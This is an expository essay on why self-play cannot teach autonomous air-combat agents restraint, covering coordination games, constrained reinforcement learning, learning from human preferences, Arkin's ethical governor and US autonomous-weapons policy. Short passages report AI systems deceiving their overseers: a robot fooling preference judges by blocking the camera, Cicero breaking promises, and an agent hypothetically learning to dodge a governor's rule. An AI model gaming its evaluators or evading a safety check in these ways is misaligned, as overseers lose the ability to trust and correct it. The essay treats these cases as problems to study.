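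Developers have good reason to put more enemies in the simulator than an agent would meet in real flight, since it learns little about fighting from encounters with airliners. The excess does no harm in a contest like the trials, where every aircraft the agent meets is an enemy. A developer could correct for the difference by telling the agent how common hostile aircraft are where it will fly, but someone has to estimate that figure, often at the start of a war, when the old figures no longer apply.

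The developers also decide how the civilians behave, and in this example they chose the 5%. A real crew might fail to answer because it is on the wrong frequency, doesn't understand the language, or is busy with an emergency, and each of these crews would fly differently.

They could instead let the simulated civilian learn for itself. It would be rewarded for surviving and the agent for sparing it, so both would gain from finding a signal. After millions of flights, the civilian might dip its left wing twice whenever a fighter approached, and the agent might always hold fire in response. Both would score perfectly in training, but no real airline crew would know the signal.

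### Agents that cooperate only with themselves

This is a well-known failure of self-play in games where players have to cooperate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, receiving 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two copies that train together learn to choose the same, arbitrary 1-point lever. An agent paired with a partner from a separate training run matches it about one time in nine and averages 0.11 points. Strangers would do best to choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out, but ordinary self-play never settles on it.

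Researchers have tested the same problem with people in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can give a hint about the color or number of the partner's cards, discard a card, or play one. The players try to build five stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and the game ends early if they play three wrong cards. Hu and colleagues asked 20 non-expert members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents, one trained by ordinary self-play and one trained by "other-play," which shuffles the colors differently for each partner so that the pair can't develop a private code based on color.

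| Agent | Average with itself | Average with separately trained agents of the same kind | Average with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 21.0 | 9.15 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 15.75 |

The other-play averages with AI partners cover all the agents trained that way, while people played with only the best one. People lost 85% of their games early with the self-play agent, compared with 45% with the other-play agent. They were not strong players, which explains some of the low scores, but each deck of cards was played once with each agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks.

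The self-play agent also did well with separately trained partners, so a developer who had tested it only with other agents would have had little warning. The problem was easier to see in agents from a simpler form of self-play, which averaged 24 points with copies of themselves and 2.5 with one another. One of them used a color hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports scores only slightly above zero for mixed pairs of learning agents.

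People can find an agent hard to work with even if it scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust, even though Hu's team had designed the other-play agent to play with strangers and nobody had designed SmartBot for that.

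One thing the agents miss is how much people infer from one another's choices. In the card game Hanabi, a card's exact chance of failing can be calculated from only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compared this figure with the actual failure rate in 425 online games. When people played with human partners, their cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. With AI partners, the difference was 16.4 points. Cards played by pairs of AI agents failed 0.6 points more often than predicted.

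Those AI agents followed written rules, so the last figure is not a result about self-play. The human figure also comes from a website whose players publish their conventions, and some of the difference arises because a helpful partner tends to hint at playable cards. Still, the comparison suggests how much information people get from a partner's choice of action. A pilot who watches an unknown aircraft slow down and turn away has to make a similar inference about why it did so.

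### DORA among strangers

Diplomacy is closer to an armed patrol's situation because it combines cooperation with conflict. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes them as gaining ground through a mix of teamwork and betrayal. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly.

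In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. DORA scored 11.0%, below the equal share of 14.3%. When they put one SearchBot among six DORAs, SearchBot scored 1.1%.

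DORA was evidently not a weak player. It had learned a way of playing that worked very well among its own copies, and outsiders did badly there, even another DORA from a separate training run. A single copy from one run playing among six from the other scored 7.5%, and 3.2% with the runs swapped.

DORA then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. DORA's average score over 50 games was 13%, which ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-High, which also learned by self-play but with a penalty for straying from human play, averaged 27% and ranked first.

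DORA's 13% in play with people is about an average score, given the standard error of 3 points. But an agent trained by the same method had beaten the best human players when there were only two sides. Starting from human examples did not solve the problem by itself. Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent that began by imitating people drifted away from human play as its self-play training continued.

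The reassurance that self-play gives in Go or a dogfight holds only for games between two sides with exactly opposed interests. Seven-player Diplomacy is also zero-sum, because the players divide a fixed total, but alliances become useful when there are more than two players. Many alliances are possible, and more computing power won't necessarily lead an agent to the ones that people use. Self-play has still produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players have little need to cooperate.

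Hanabi and Diplomacy both have a clear score, so the trouble in these games came from training the agents with partners who behaved unlike people, not from a missing value of *c*. Even a developer who found the right *c* would still have this second problem with the airliner. The comparison is limited, because nobody in these experiments had to recognize a civilian, and the human players had agreed to play and knew the rules.

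### Friendly fire already counts against a pilot

Air forces do score some kinds of restraint. Exercise organizers know who is flying every aircraft and can count friendly-fire kills, and ACE's simulated team fights included restrictions against hitting friendly aircraft. So at least part of restraint has a clear reward, and an agent can learn it the same way it learns to turn and shoot.

This objection is right, and it covers much of what went wrong in 1994. A developer could put Black Hawks in some simulated intercepts and Hinds in others, and deduct points for each Black Hawk the agent destroyed. The agent would probably learn that one fast pass is not enough. Two agents could also learn to report uncertainty to each other, which the wingman failed to do. After the shootdown, the military made hundreds of corrections, including adding Black Hawk flight times to the daily schedule of air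 missions. Many of these resembled fixing a bad input to the agent.

Friendly fire is easy to score because the organizers know which aircraft are friendly and everyone agrees that shooting one down is wrong, but they still have to choose the penalty. If a friendly kill cancels an enemy one, *c* is 1, and an agent will shoot at an aircraft it rates as 40% likely to be hostile, which no commander would accept from a pilot.

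The exercise also leaves open what the agent should do after it identifies the aircraft correctly. Suppose the two helicopters had been Hinds flying home or carrying wounded soldiers. A rule against hitting friendly aircraft would not have protected them, and the coalition would have had to decide what it was willing to do to enforce its ban.

### Restraint between enemies who meet again

Enemies can also learn to spare each other out of self-interest. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Axelrod compared this with parts of the Western Front in the First World War, where opposing units that faced each other for weeks avoided shooting to kill as long as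 the other side did the same.

Suppose two enemy patrols meet repeatedly. If both hold fire, each gets 3 points, and if both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. After every meeting, they have a probability *d* of meeting again, and a patrol that has been attacked once never holds fire again. A patrol that always holds fire expects a total of 3/(1 − *d*), while one that attacks now expects 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding fire scores at least as well when *d* is 0.5 or more, so the patrols can learn restraint without a separate reward for it.

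The trials gave agents no chance to learn restraint, because each fight started afresh and a spared opponent could not return the favor. A developer could build a simulator in which agents meet repeatedly, but self-play might still not find the peaceful solution. Jakob Foerster and colleagues showed in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018) that ordinary learning agents in a repeated game of this kind mostly learned to betray each other, while agents that took account of how their opponent would learn came to cooperate. DORA's success among its own copies suggests that self-play can sometimes produce working alliances, but that these may not extend to unfamiliar players.

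A greater difficulty is that reciprocity protects only those who can retaliate or have someone to do it for them. If the patrol meets unarmed aircraft instead, attacking earns 5 points every time and holding fire earns 3, however likely another meeting is. Parachuting airmen get some protection because their side may capture or shoot at the other side's crews, and an airliner from a powerful country gets some too. A refugee flight from a defeated country gets none, though the obligation not to shoot it is just as strong.

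### People chose the dogfight's score too

Self-play cannot determine *c*, just as it could not have determined APL's scoring rules. Agents still learned to dogfight with a score chosen by hand, so it's fair to ask why choosing one by hand should stop them from learning restraint.

This is the best of the three objections. It shows that the claim "no score defines restraint" is wrong if it means that nobody can write such a score, since the example with *c* gives one. Tactics also involve value judgments, such as how much risk to its own aircraft and pilot an air force will accept in a head-on attack.

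The two scores differ in how people can check them. Engineers can fire a real gun at different ranges, compare the hits with the simulator's cone, and correct the cone, but they can't use a test range to determine whether *c* should be 10 or 100. Competition also helps people check tactical scores. When PHANG-MAN broke off its attacks too early, it lost to Falco, and Lockheed's team could look for the cause. A team that sets *c* too low can't see the mistake in its win rate, because its agent shoots sooner than a more careful one and will probably win more fights. A tournament that counts only wins would therefore favor the less careful agent.

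Pilots also agree far more about what it means to win a dogfight than commanders, lawyers and the public agree about how many enemy aircraft are worth one airliner. A country could settle on a figure through some political process, but it would have to do so before training started.

### The argument over autonomous weapons

People who disagree about autonomous weapons often disagree about this choice. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot does not have to protect itself and can hold fire when it is unsure of its target. In the example above, this would lower the penalty for letting a hostile aircraft go. If that penalty fell from 1 to 0, the threshold for *c* = 10 would rise from 0.83 to 0.91. But it would fall to 0 only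 if nothing except the agent's own aircraft were at stake. If the unknown aircraft is a bomber heading for a city, most of the harm from letting it go would fall on the people there.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former Air Force lawyer, also rejects the view that autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves. He argues that their legality depends on how people use them, and that people can set limits on that use before sending the weapons out. On this view, an authorized person could choose *c*, just as commanders already decide how much risk to civilians to accept in a strike.

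Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and angle of attack that do the least harm to civilians, and he accepts that computers can help with it. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies that harm at all, and he thinks there is no objective measure for this. Self-play suits the easy problem because the developers have already decided what counts as harm and how much it matters.

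The American philosopher Peter Asaro goes further in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), arguing that a person must make the decision to kill, because applying the law to a particular case takes human judgment and the person who might die is owed that judgment. His objection would stand even if everyone agreed on *c* and the agent identified aircraft better than any pilot.

Arkin and his critics disagree less about self-play than about weapons. His design has a separate "ethical governor," which checks a proposed attack against limits that people have written and blocks it if it breaks them. He did not propose that robots learn restraint by fighting one another.

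## Ways to give restraint a training signal

An agent can't learn from self-play how bad it is to shoot a civilian aircraft, so people have to teach it another way. They can set a limit on harm, judge example cases, provide records of how people behave, or write rules that block a shot. Researchers have tried all four, though mostly on problems very different from air combat.

### A limit on harm

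In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent collects as much reward as it can while its expected harm stays below a limit *d*. If *R* is the total reward and *H* the total harm, the problem is to find the policy π that

maximizes E[*R*], subject to E[*H*] ≤ *d*,

where E means the average over many runs with that policy. Most learning methods need a single score, so developers usually build the limit into the score. This is the Lagrangian form:

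max over π, min over μ ≥ 0, of E[*R*] − μ(E[*H*] − *d*).

The multiplier μ sets how heavily harm counts against the agent's score. The agent learns the policy that scores best under the current μ. After each round of training, the software raises μ if harm was above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if harm was under the limit. Without this method, developers adjust the penalty by hand, for example by raising the penalty for flying too low until the agent stops doing it.

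Suppose an agent meets 300 unknown aircraft. Based on the signs, 100 of them each have a 99% chance of being hostile, another 100 a 90% chance, and the last 100 a 50% chance. As in the earlier example with the penalty *c*, the agent earns 1 point for shooting a hostile aircraft and loses 1 for letting a hostile one go. Harm is the number of civilian aircraft it shoots.

| Limit on civilian aircraft shot | What the agent shoots | Hostile aircraft shot | Price μ that leads to this |
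|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 99% group | 99 | 18 to 198 |
| 6 | The 99% group and half of the 90% group | 144 | 18 |
| 11 | The 99% and 90% groups | 189 | 2 to 18 |
| 61 | Everything | 239 | 0 to 2 |

Suppose the limit is 6 civilian aircraft and the penalty μ starts at 0. The agent shoots everything, including 61 civilian aircraft, which is 55 over the limit. If the software raises μ by a tenth of the excess each round, μ goes to 5.5. The agent then spares the 50% group but still shoots 11 civilian aircraft, so μ rises by 0.5 a round and reaches 18 after 25 more rounds. Above 18, the agent also spares the 90% group and shoots only 1 civilian aircraft, so μ falls again and settles around 18.

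The software could find the penalty of 18 only because someone had chosen the limit of 6. A commander may well find a limit easier to choose than a penalty, since he can compare it with the record of human pilots. People also have to define harm, and the definition in this example doesn't include shooting an enemy airman under a parachute. The developers could count such shootings separately and set their limit at zero, which suits an absolute ban better than any finite penalty does.

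A limit on average harm has some odd consequences. With a limit of 6, the best policy shoots half of a group of aircraft that all look equally suspicious, choosing them in effect at random. If better sensors then removed the one mistake in the 99% group, the agent would use the spare allowance to shoot more of the doubtful aircraft, and it would still shoot six civilians.

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei tested the method in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in 18 environments, most of them with hazards. The limit, *d*, was 25 units of harm per run. Agents trained with the Lagrangian form stayed close to the limit, while agents trained without one earned more reward but did far more harm. Constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate method, kept to the limit less well, which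 the researchers attributed to its approximations.

Those robots could sense the hazards, and the computer counted every contact. An agent deciding whether to fire would rarely get such a reliable count outside a simulator whose developers have labeled the civilians.

### Learning the score from people's judgments

Officers and lawyers who can't agree on a limit may still be able to look at two encounters and say which pilot acted better. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues built a reward from comparisons of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward *r* for each clip, so that

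probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

The agent trains on this learned reward and produces new clips for people to judge. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Learning a reward from human feedback is promising for restraint because people can often recognize good judgment without being able to define it. A panel might judge a few thousand simulated intercepts, and the agent could then practice on millions more using a reward learned from the panel's judgments.

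Disagreement among the judges is harder to deal with. If 60 of 100 officers think the pilot should have held fire, the learned reward for holding fire is higher than the reward for shooting by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The network would learn the same gap whether all 100 officers found it a close call or two camps were each certain. An agent that picks the higher score would hold fire every time. Always holding fire does little damage in a close call, but a sharp split is a good reason to refer the case to someone with authority.

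The options people compare also affect which one gets the highest reward. Suppose 55 officers prefer holding fire to taking a second look, and a second look to shooting. The other 45 prefer a second look, then shooting, then holding fire. If the panel compares only holding fire with a second look, holding fire wins 55 to 45. If shooting is also an option and each officer compares every pair, a second look wins 145 of its 200 comparisons and holding fire wins 110, so a second look gets the highest reward. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that learning from preferences this way amounts to this kind of vote count, which the developers may not realize they have chosen.

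Agents can also learn to fool the judges. OpenAI's account of the 2017 work describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. An agent whose judges see only its radar picture could similarly learn to create encounters in which a shot looks justified.

### In the Moment

DARPA announced its In the Moment program in March 2022. In an answer to bidders, DARPA (2025) said it wanted the program to address "difficult decisions where experts often disagree", not AI trained for tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. The program began with medical triage, in which medics with too little time or equipment decide whom to treat first. DARPA's call for proposals gives two examples of fully autonomous triage, one for small military units and one for the commander of a combat support hospital.

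The method matches an algorithm to particular people. According to DARPA, researchers give trusted humans hard scenarios and use their answers to estimate the attributes that guide their decisions. They then give the algorithm the same scenarios and see where its answers fall in the range of human ones. Suppose risk aversion is scored from 0 to 1, and one medic scores 0.8 and another 0.2. An algorithm that scores 0.7 matches the first medic well and the second poorly, and researchers don't have to decide which medic is right.

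DARPA assigned Raytheon BBN and SoarTech, which also worked on trust for ACE, to measure the human attributes. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research were to build the algorithms, and CACI was to run the evaluation.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes one of the program's datasets. Researchers chose the attributes from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. They wrote 62 scenarios, each with several possible choices, and labeled the choices as high or low on an attribute. To test a language model, they described the desired attribute in its instructions and checked whether it picked the matching choice. This did not require retraining the model.

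*ALIGN* (2025), a tool for comparing such decision-makers, uses the same six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. In one scenario, a thief is more seriously injured than the other patient. A model with no particular instructions treats the thief first for that reason, but a model told to weigh moral desert (what people deserve for their conduct) might treat the other patient first.

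Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that in the first phase the company's algorithms matched human decision-makers on several attributes, did better than baseline models and earned higher trust ratings. This is a contractor's account of its own work, but the evaluator's findings are consistent with it. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay of CACI, says that alignment predicts trust, and that alignment on several attributes predicts whether people will delegate to the algorithm.

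These results suggest that people trust an algorithm that decides as they would, but they don't show that the algorithm decides well. A medic who unfairly favors some patients would presumably trust an algorithm that does the same. To use the approach in air combat, DARPA might estimate the *c* of a commander whom pilots trust and give it to the agent. That would avoid having to resolve the disagreement among experts, but someone would have to choose the commander, and the people in the unknown aircraft would have no say in that choice.

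The program has since moved away from the battlefield. DARPA had planned to follow triage for small units with triage for mass casualties, but according to Kitware, the second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and to delegation with no human supervising the decision. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (January 2026) describes the new problem as balancing confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, a defender may have to decide whether to shut down a hospital's network to stop a data theft. The program also funded *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which applied the idea to civilian decisions, but none of these studies tested an algorithm on whether to fire a weapon.

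### Self-play that stays close to people

For Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent that outscored DORA among people, the developers first trained a network to imitate recorded human games. In self-play, the agent then earned its usual score minus a penalty for straying from what a person would probably do. For a single decision, the best policy is

π(*a*) proportional to τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*k*),

where τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose action *a*, *Q*(*a*) is the score the agent expects from it, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty.

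Suppose pilots hold fire in 90% of encounters of a certain kind, and the agent expects 1 more point from shooting. If *k* is 4, the agent shoots 12% of the time, close to the pilots' 10%. That rises to 23% if *k* is 1 and 86% if *k* is 0.25. The developers supply the human records and choose *k*, and the agent learns how far to depart from the pilots' habit.

If people never take an action, its τ is 0, and the formula gives it a probability of 0 however well it scores. This could protect parachuting airmen, which no value of *c* would do. In practice, an imitation network gives almost every action some small probability, so developers would still want an explicit ban.

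Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus, with different penalties, in the same Diplomacy tournament as DORA. Both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a similar method with a language model to negotiate. Over 40 online games with 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

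Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky applied the idea to simulated driving in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024). Their cars reached their goals 93% of the time, collided 3% of the time, and drove more like people. Driving resembles flying near strangers more than a board game does, but a 3% collision rate would be far too high on a real road.

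The obvious difficulty in training restraint is a lack of data. The Diplomacy agents could learn from tens of thousands of human games, but air forces have no comparable archive of decisions to hold fire. Simulated encounters with human pilots could fill some of the gap if the pilots behave as they would with real missiles.

An agent that stays close to human behavior also copies human faults. In *AI Deception* (2023), Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues describe games in which Cicero broke promises to other players, although Meta had tried to make it honest. The F-15 pilots' mistakes in 1994 were human ones too. If many pilots make one hurried pass and see what they expect to see, an agent trained on their records will tend to do the same.

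### A separate check on the weapon

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor checks each attack against rules that people write, so the final check is not learned. The rules are prohibitions, which come mainly from the laws of war, and obligations, which come from the mission's orders. The governor permits an attack only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it.

If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and aim points for the combination that achieves the military purpose with the least harm to civilians. If it finds no acceptable combination, it withholds fire. Noel Sharkey calls this search the easy problem of proportionality, and it relies on people having already settled the hard problem.

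In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan tested a prototype in simulation. One scenario drew on a 2006 event in which a US drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan, and commanders did not strike because their rules protected cemeteries. In the simulation, the governor also withheld fire. The test shows that the software can correctly apply a rule to a place already identified as a cemetery, but not that a drone could reliably identify one.

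The robot learns very little in this design. A companion program, which Arkin calls the ethical adaptor, compares the damage from each attack with the damage the governor predicted. If the actual damage is much worse, the adaptor restricts the weapons available for the rest of the mission. It can only make the rules stricter, so a run of successful attacks never loosens them.

Arkin bases his case for this partly on how people behave. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines in Iraq agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He also points out that people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. The lead F-15 pilot in the 1994 shootdown plausibly did this.

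Sharkey's main objection is that the governor depends on information robots don't have. They can't reliably distinguish a fighter from a frightened civilian, and if they misidentify someone, the governor will approve the wrong attack. He also dislikes words such as "ethical" and "guilt" for this software, because they may lead people to credit it with moral understanding. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield add that such software is easy to corrupt. They built a robot that helped a person, then changed a small part of its code to make it compete with the person or mislead them.

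The objection about information is strong for rules such as "do not attack civilians" but weaker for rules about procedure. In the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, a governor that blocked attacks on friendly aircraft would still have allowed the shots if it had accepted the pilots' identification. A governor that locked the missiles until the pilots had reported to the command element would have stopped them, at least until someone answered. The computer would only have needed to check that a message had gone out and a reply had come back, without recognizing the helicopters itself.

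If an agent trains through self-play with the governor switched on and still earns points for kills, it will learn whatever gets a shot approved. For example, if the governor blocks a shot when the camera shows a red cross, the agent may learn to approach from a side where no cross is painted. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving the governor out of training, but then the agent won't practice what to do when a shot is blocked.

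### Measuring how hard a decision is

Another DARPA program, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), could help people decide which cases a machine should handle. DARPA wants ways to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to operate in it. In 2024 it announced contracts with seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware, CoVar and the University of New South Wales. The program does not build weapons or the algorithms that control them.

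The teams are to build software that generates many versions of a military scenario, so that researchers can change one detail at a time. They might start with an unidentified aircraft over open sea, then move it toward a city, then add an airliner's transponder signal that cuts in and out. A good measure would show how much each change adds to the difficulty. DARPA also has a group of advisers on ethical, legal and social questions.

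Disagreement among experts is one possible measure of how hard a case is. If 95 of 100 officers would hold fire in one case and 55 in another, the second is probably harder. A developer could let an agent act in cases like the first and refer cases like the second to a person. This would preserve information that is lost when a learned reward turns a split panel into a small difference in score.

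But a case can look easy because someone is missing a fact. The lead pilot in 1994 was confident that he had seen Hinds, and an agent with the same information might have rated the decision as simple. A useful measure has to account for what the agent doesn't know, such as whether friendly helicopters are flying in the area. As of 2026, ASIMOV does not appear to have published a validated scale or results from one.

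### Leaving the decision to a person

US policy does not require a machine to learn restraint. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate". It also doesn't require a human operator in the loop, although a defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it sets out how officials can approve one.

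Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

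A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need this review. It may control the timing of the shot, but it may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An aircraft would appear to fit this definition if a pilot chose the opponent and an agent like ACE's then flew the fight and fired. An uncrewed wingman ordered to attack one particular aircraft would fit it too. A wingman ordered to stop anything that crosses a line would be selecting its own targets and would normally need the review.

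The directive also exempts some operator-supervised autonomous weapons, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are exempt if they select only "materiel targets". The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define materiel. A missile clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a crewed fighter does, and the answer could matter a great deal for uncrewed wingmen.

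The policy has the same structure as constrained reinforcement learning. Developers should reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the policy distinguishes from "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It gives no value for *d*, so the officials who approve a weapon have to decide what level is acceptable.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December,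 so the 2023 text is still the one to use. The memorandum says the update should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but it doesn't say whether to keep the sentence on human judgment.

Just Security argued in July that the directive needs tighter definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The Pentagon has also been slow to carry out its wider plan for responsible AI, which the directive tells developers to follow. As of April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete, and in February the office in charge had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, according to GAO findings reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

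### When there is no time to judge

The main objection to relying on a person is that a fight at machine speed may be over before he can judge it. Pentagon doctrine has begun to reflect this. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes revised targeting rules that the military approved in April 2026. According to the rules, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also warn that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

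The strength of the objection depends on which decision has to be fast. Two jets closing at 1,250 feet per second take more than three minutes to meet from 40 nautical miles apart, so a pilot who detects another aircraft at that distance has time to call a controller and ask who it is. From 3,000 feet, where the gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials began to do damage, they take 2.4 seconds. A person can therefore often decide whether to fight an aircraft before the agent has to fly the fight. In 1994, about eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shots, and the pilots' mistake wasn't due to a lack of time.

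But some decisions come up only after the fight has started. An opposing aircraft may turn for home, or its crew may bail out. The directive has a person decide when the target is selected, and these aircraft were legitimate targets at that point. A pilot directing several aircraft would have to notice the change, understand it and call off the right agent, perhaps within two or three seconds. Developers could instead let the agent stop on its own and require a person's approval only to resume. The agent would then lose some fights to opponents who pretend to give up, so someone would have to decide how many losses to accept.

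A person with formal authority over a decision may also have little chance to judge it. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. The system had classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery. The soldiers had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had not prepared them well to identify false alarms.

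Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit. He told a conference that people must first have confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). To test this, evaluators would have to include aircraft that the agent should leave alone and set a limit on mistakes beforehand.
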